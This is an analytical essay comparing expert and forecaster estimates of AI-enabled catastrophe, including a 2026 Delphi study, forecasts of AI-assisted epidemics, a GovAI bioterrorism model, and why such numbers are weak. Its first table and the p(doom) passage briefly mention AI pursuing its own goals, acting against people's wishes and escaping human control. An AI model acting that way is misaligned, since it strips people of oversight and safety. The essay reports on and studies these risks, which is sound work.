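The largest recent survey comparing dangers from AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study consulted 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk but rated the severity only of those in which they claimed expertise. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

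They did this for two futures. In the first, governments and companies do nothing new to reduce the risks of AI, and in the second they make practical, cost-effective efforts. The average probabilities of catastrophe were:

| Type of risk | Nothing new | Practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks: people use AI to develop or use weapons, or to attack computer systems | 21.0% | 12% |
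| Dangerous capabilities: AI has abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or pursuit of its own goals | 21.5% | 12% |

The two rows overlap, so adding them together would count some cases twice. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a case in which AI helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in either. The second row also includes AI systems that act against people's wishes, which is not misuse. The first row combines national programmes for autonomous weapons with lone criminals who use ordinary AI tools, and has no separate figures for nuclear, biological or cyber attacks.

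### A catastrophe in which nobody dies

Harm counted as catastrophic in this study if it included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy around the world. A cyberattack that cost companies just over $100 billion, or about $12 for each person in the world, would qualify even if it hurt nobody.

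An attack about seven times as expensive as WannaCry and NotPetya combined would reach the $100 billion threshold. Experts may also have counted many smaller losses, because the question covered five years and $20 billion a year would be enough. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some types of AI risk already seemed to cause more damage than that every year.

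The published average does not show how much of the 21% comes from events with mass deaths. The chance of a million deaths would be about 5% if three-quarters of the 21% came from financial or political harm alone, and about 1% if 95% of it did. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, perhaps financial loss because it is easy to count, and that they may have imagined different routes to the same threshold.

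The low financial threshold may also help explain why the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with practical efforts to prevent it. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. Saeri and colleagues caution against this kind of calculation because the risks are probably connected and because they didn't ask the experts for a combined probability.

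Estimates are much lower for a much higher death toll. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of AI causing some 800 million deaths by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, according to Saeri and colleagues. The two groups did not necessarily disagree, since a disaster that kills a million people is far more likely than one that kills a tenth of humanity.

### Forecasts of a man-made epidemic

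*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again assuming AI had reached various levels of ability.

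The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If AI instead enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if governments also required the leading models to stay closed, companies protected them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and the law made DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders. The 0.4% therefore doesn't apply to today's world, where anybody can download capable open-weight models.

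Most of the participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Later forecasts do not support the inference that the risk was therefore 1.5% a year. The institute surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists in connection with Active Site's laboratory trial, which began that summer, and their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups were different and the second survey also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. It still suggests that people do not always raise their estimates as much as others had said they would.

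The same survey included a forecast that could be checked against a result, which is rare in this field. The median forecaster expected 27% of the beginners with AI to complete the three core laboratory tasks, but only 5% did. The superforecasters predicted 16% and the virologists 40%. This is weak evidence that superforecasters are better judges than specialists, because it comes from one trial and only 17 virologists, and the Forecasting Research Institute does not claim to have shown it.

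Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on the written test and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. Making all the forecasts more alarming, or all of them less alarming, could not have corrected both errors.

Sixty-five of the 77 forecasters reconsidered the risk of an outbreak after learning the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

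GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* builds an estimate from stated assumptions, using past cases and expert judgement. If AI helped an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this with 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies that an average epidemic of this kind would kill about 1.4 million people (12,000 ÷ 0.0085). Readers can challenge individual assumptions, which is much harder with a survey that collects only final answers.

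The main estimates refer to quite different things:

| Source | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks cause a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Five years to 2030 | 21%, or 12% with practical efforts |
| Forecasting tournaments, cited by Saeri and colleagues | AI causes about 800 million deaths | By 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |
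| Forecasting Research Institute | People cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | One year, 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists |
| GovAI | A lone attacker causes an epidemic | Any one year | 0.15%, or 1.0% with substantial help from AI |

Converting yearly figures to the same period removes part of the difference. A risk of 1.5% a year amounts to about 7% over five years, a third of the Delphi study's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. The epidemic estimate is lower even though its death threshold is a tenth of the Delphi study's, but the Delphi figure also covers other weapons and events with no deaths.

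### Why the numbers are weak

People who choose to study a danger tend to think it is serious. Saeri and colleagues invited some of their experts and let others nominate themselves through a public form. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part. They acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that asking people only about their own specialities may raise the estimates further. When they asked all the experts to choose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, only 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, though this was the most common choice.

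The format of the question could also have influenced the answers. A person with no idea how severe the harm would be might share the 100 points equally among the five levels, which would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the experts' average of 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts did not simply do this, because their average severity was 3.49 on a scale of one to five, while equal shares would give 3. But the five levels may have led them to give higher figures than if they had been asked only for the chance of a catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites another survey, of 2,778 AI researchers, in which the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction varied from 38% to 51% with the wording of the question.

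Averages can hide deep disagreement. If 80 experts out of 100 put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other 20 put it at 85%, the average is 21%, an estimate none of them gave. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about catastrophic outcomes. The study's margin of error for weapons and cyberattacks, from 15% to 27.5%, shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far it is from the truth.

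The median is less sensitive to a few extreme answers, but it too hides disagreement. The middle half of the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's second survey gave answers from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range became much narrower after they saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts. They may have learned something useful or just moved closer to the group.

Nobody has a track record of forecasting events this rare. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, so researchers could compare many of their answers with what happened. The chance of ten years without a man-made epidemic is 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year and 86% if it is 1.5%, so ten years without one would hardly help to decide between the two estimates.

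It is sometimes unclear which event a probability estimate refers to. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes how AI researchers quote a "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Some people who give such figures mean extinction, and others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put his p(doom) at 99.99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

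Carpenter and colleagues argue that nobody has yet imagined some of the disasters that advanced AI could cause. If they are right, the estimates have a more basic problem than unclear wording. An expert who gives a single figure for "weapons and cyberattacks" has to include disasters nobody has imagined, and cannot work through the steps that would lead to them.

### Why forecasters estimate anyway

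Vermeer doubts that such predictions are very useful to governments, and his team studied mechanisms instead. Forecasters answer that anyone who decides whether to spend money on prevention is relying on a probability, even if they refuse to state it. Carpenter and colleagues also argue that even with light regulation, companies or regulators will have to estimate the risks, so they need a good method.

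Suppose that a programme to screen DNA orders would cost $1 billion a year and halve the chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. If a government values each life at $10 million, the epidemic would cost it $1 trillion, and the programme is worth its price when:

*½ × yearly probability × $1 trillion > $1 billion*

The yearly probability therefore has to exceed 0.2%. A government that rejects the programme because the risk is "too uncertain to estimate" is acting as if the probability were lower. Its officials may be right, but nobody can ask them to defend the figure if they do not state it.

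The example also shows when poor estimates are good enough. At this price, the disagreement among forecasters matters, since a probability of 0.3% would justify the programme and 0.005% would not. If the programme cost $10 million, any probability above 0.002% would justify it, so even a forecaster who put the risk at 0.005% should support it.
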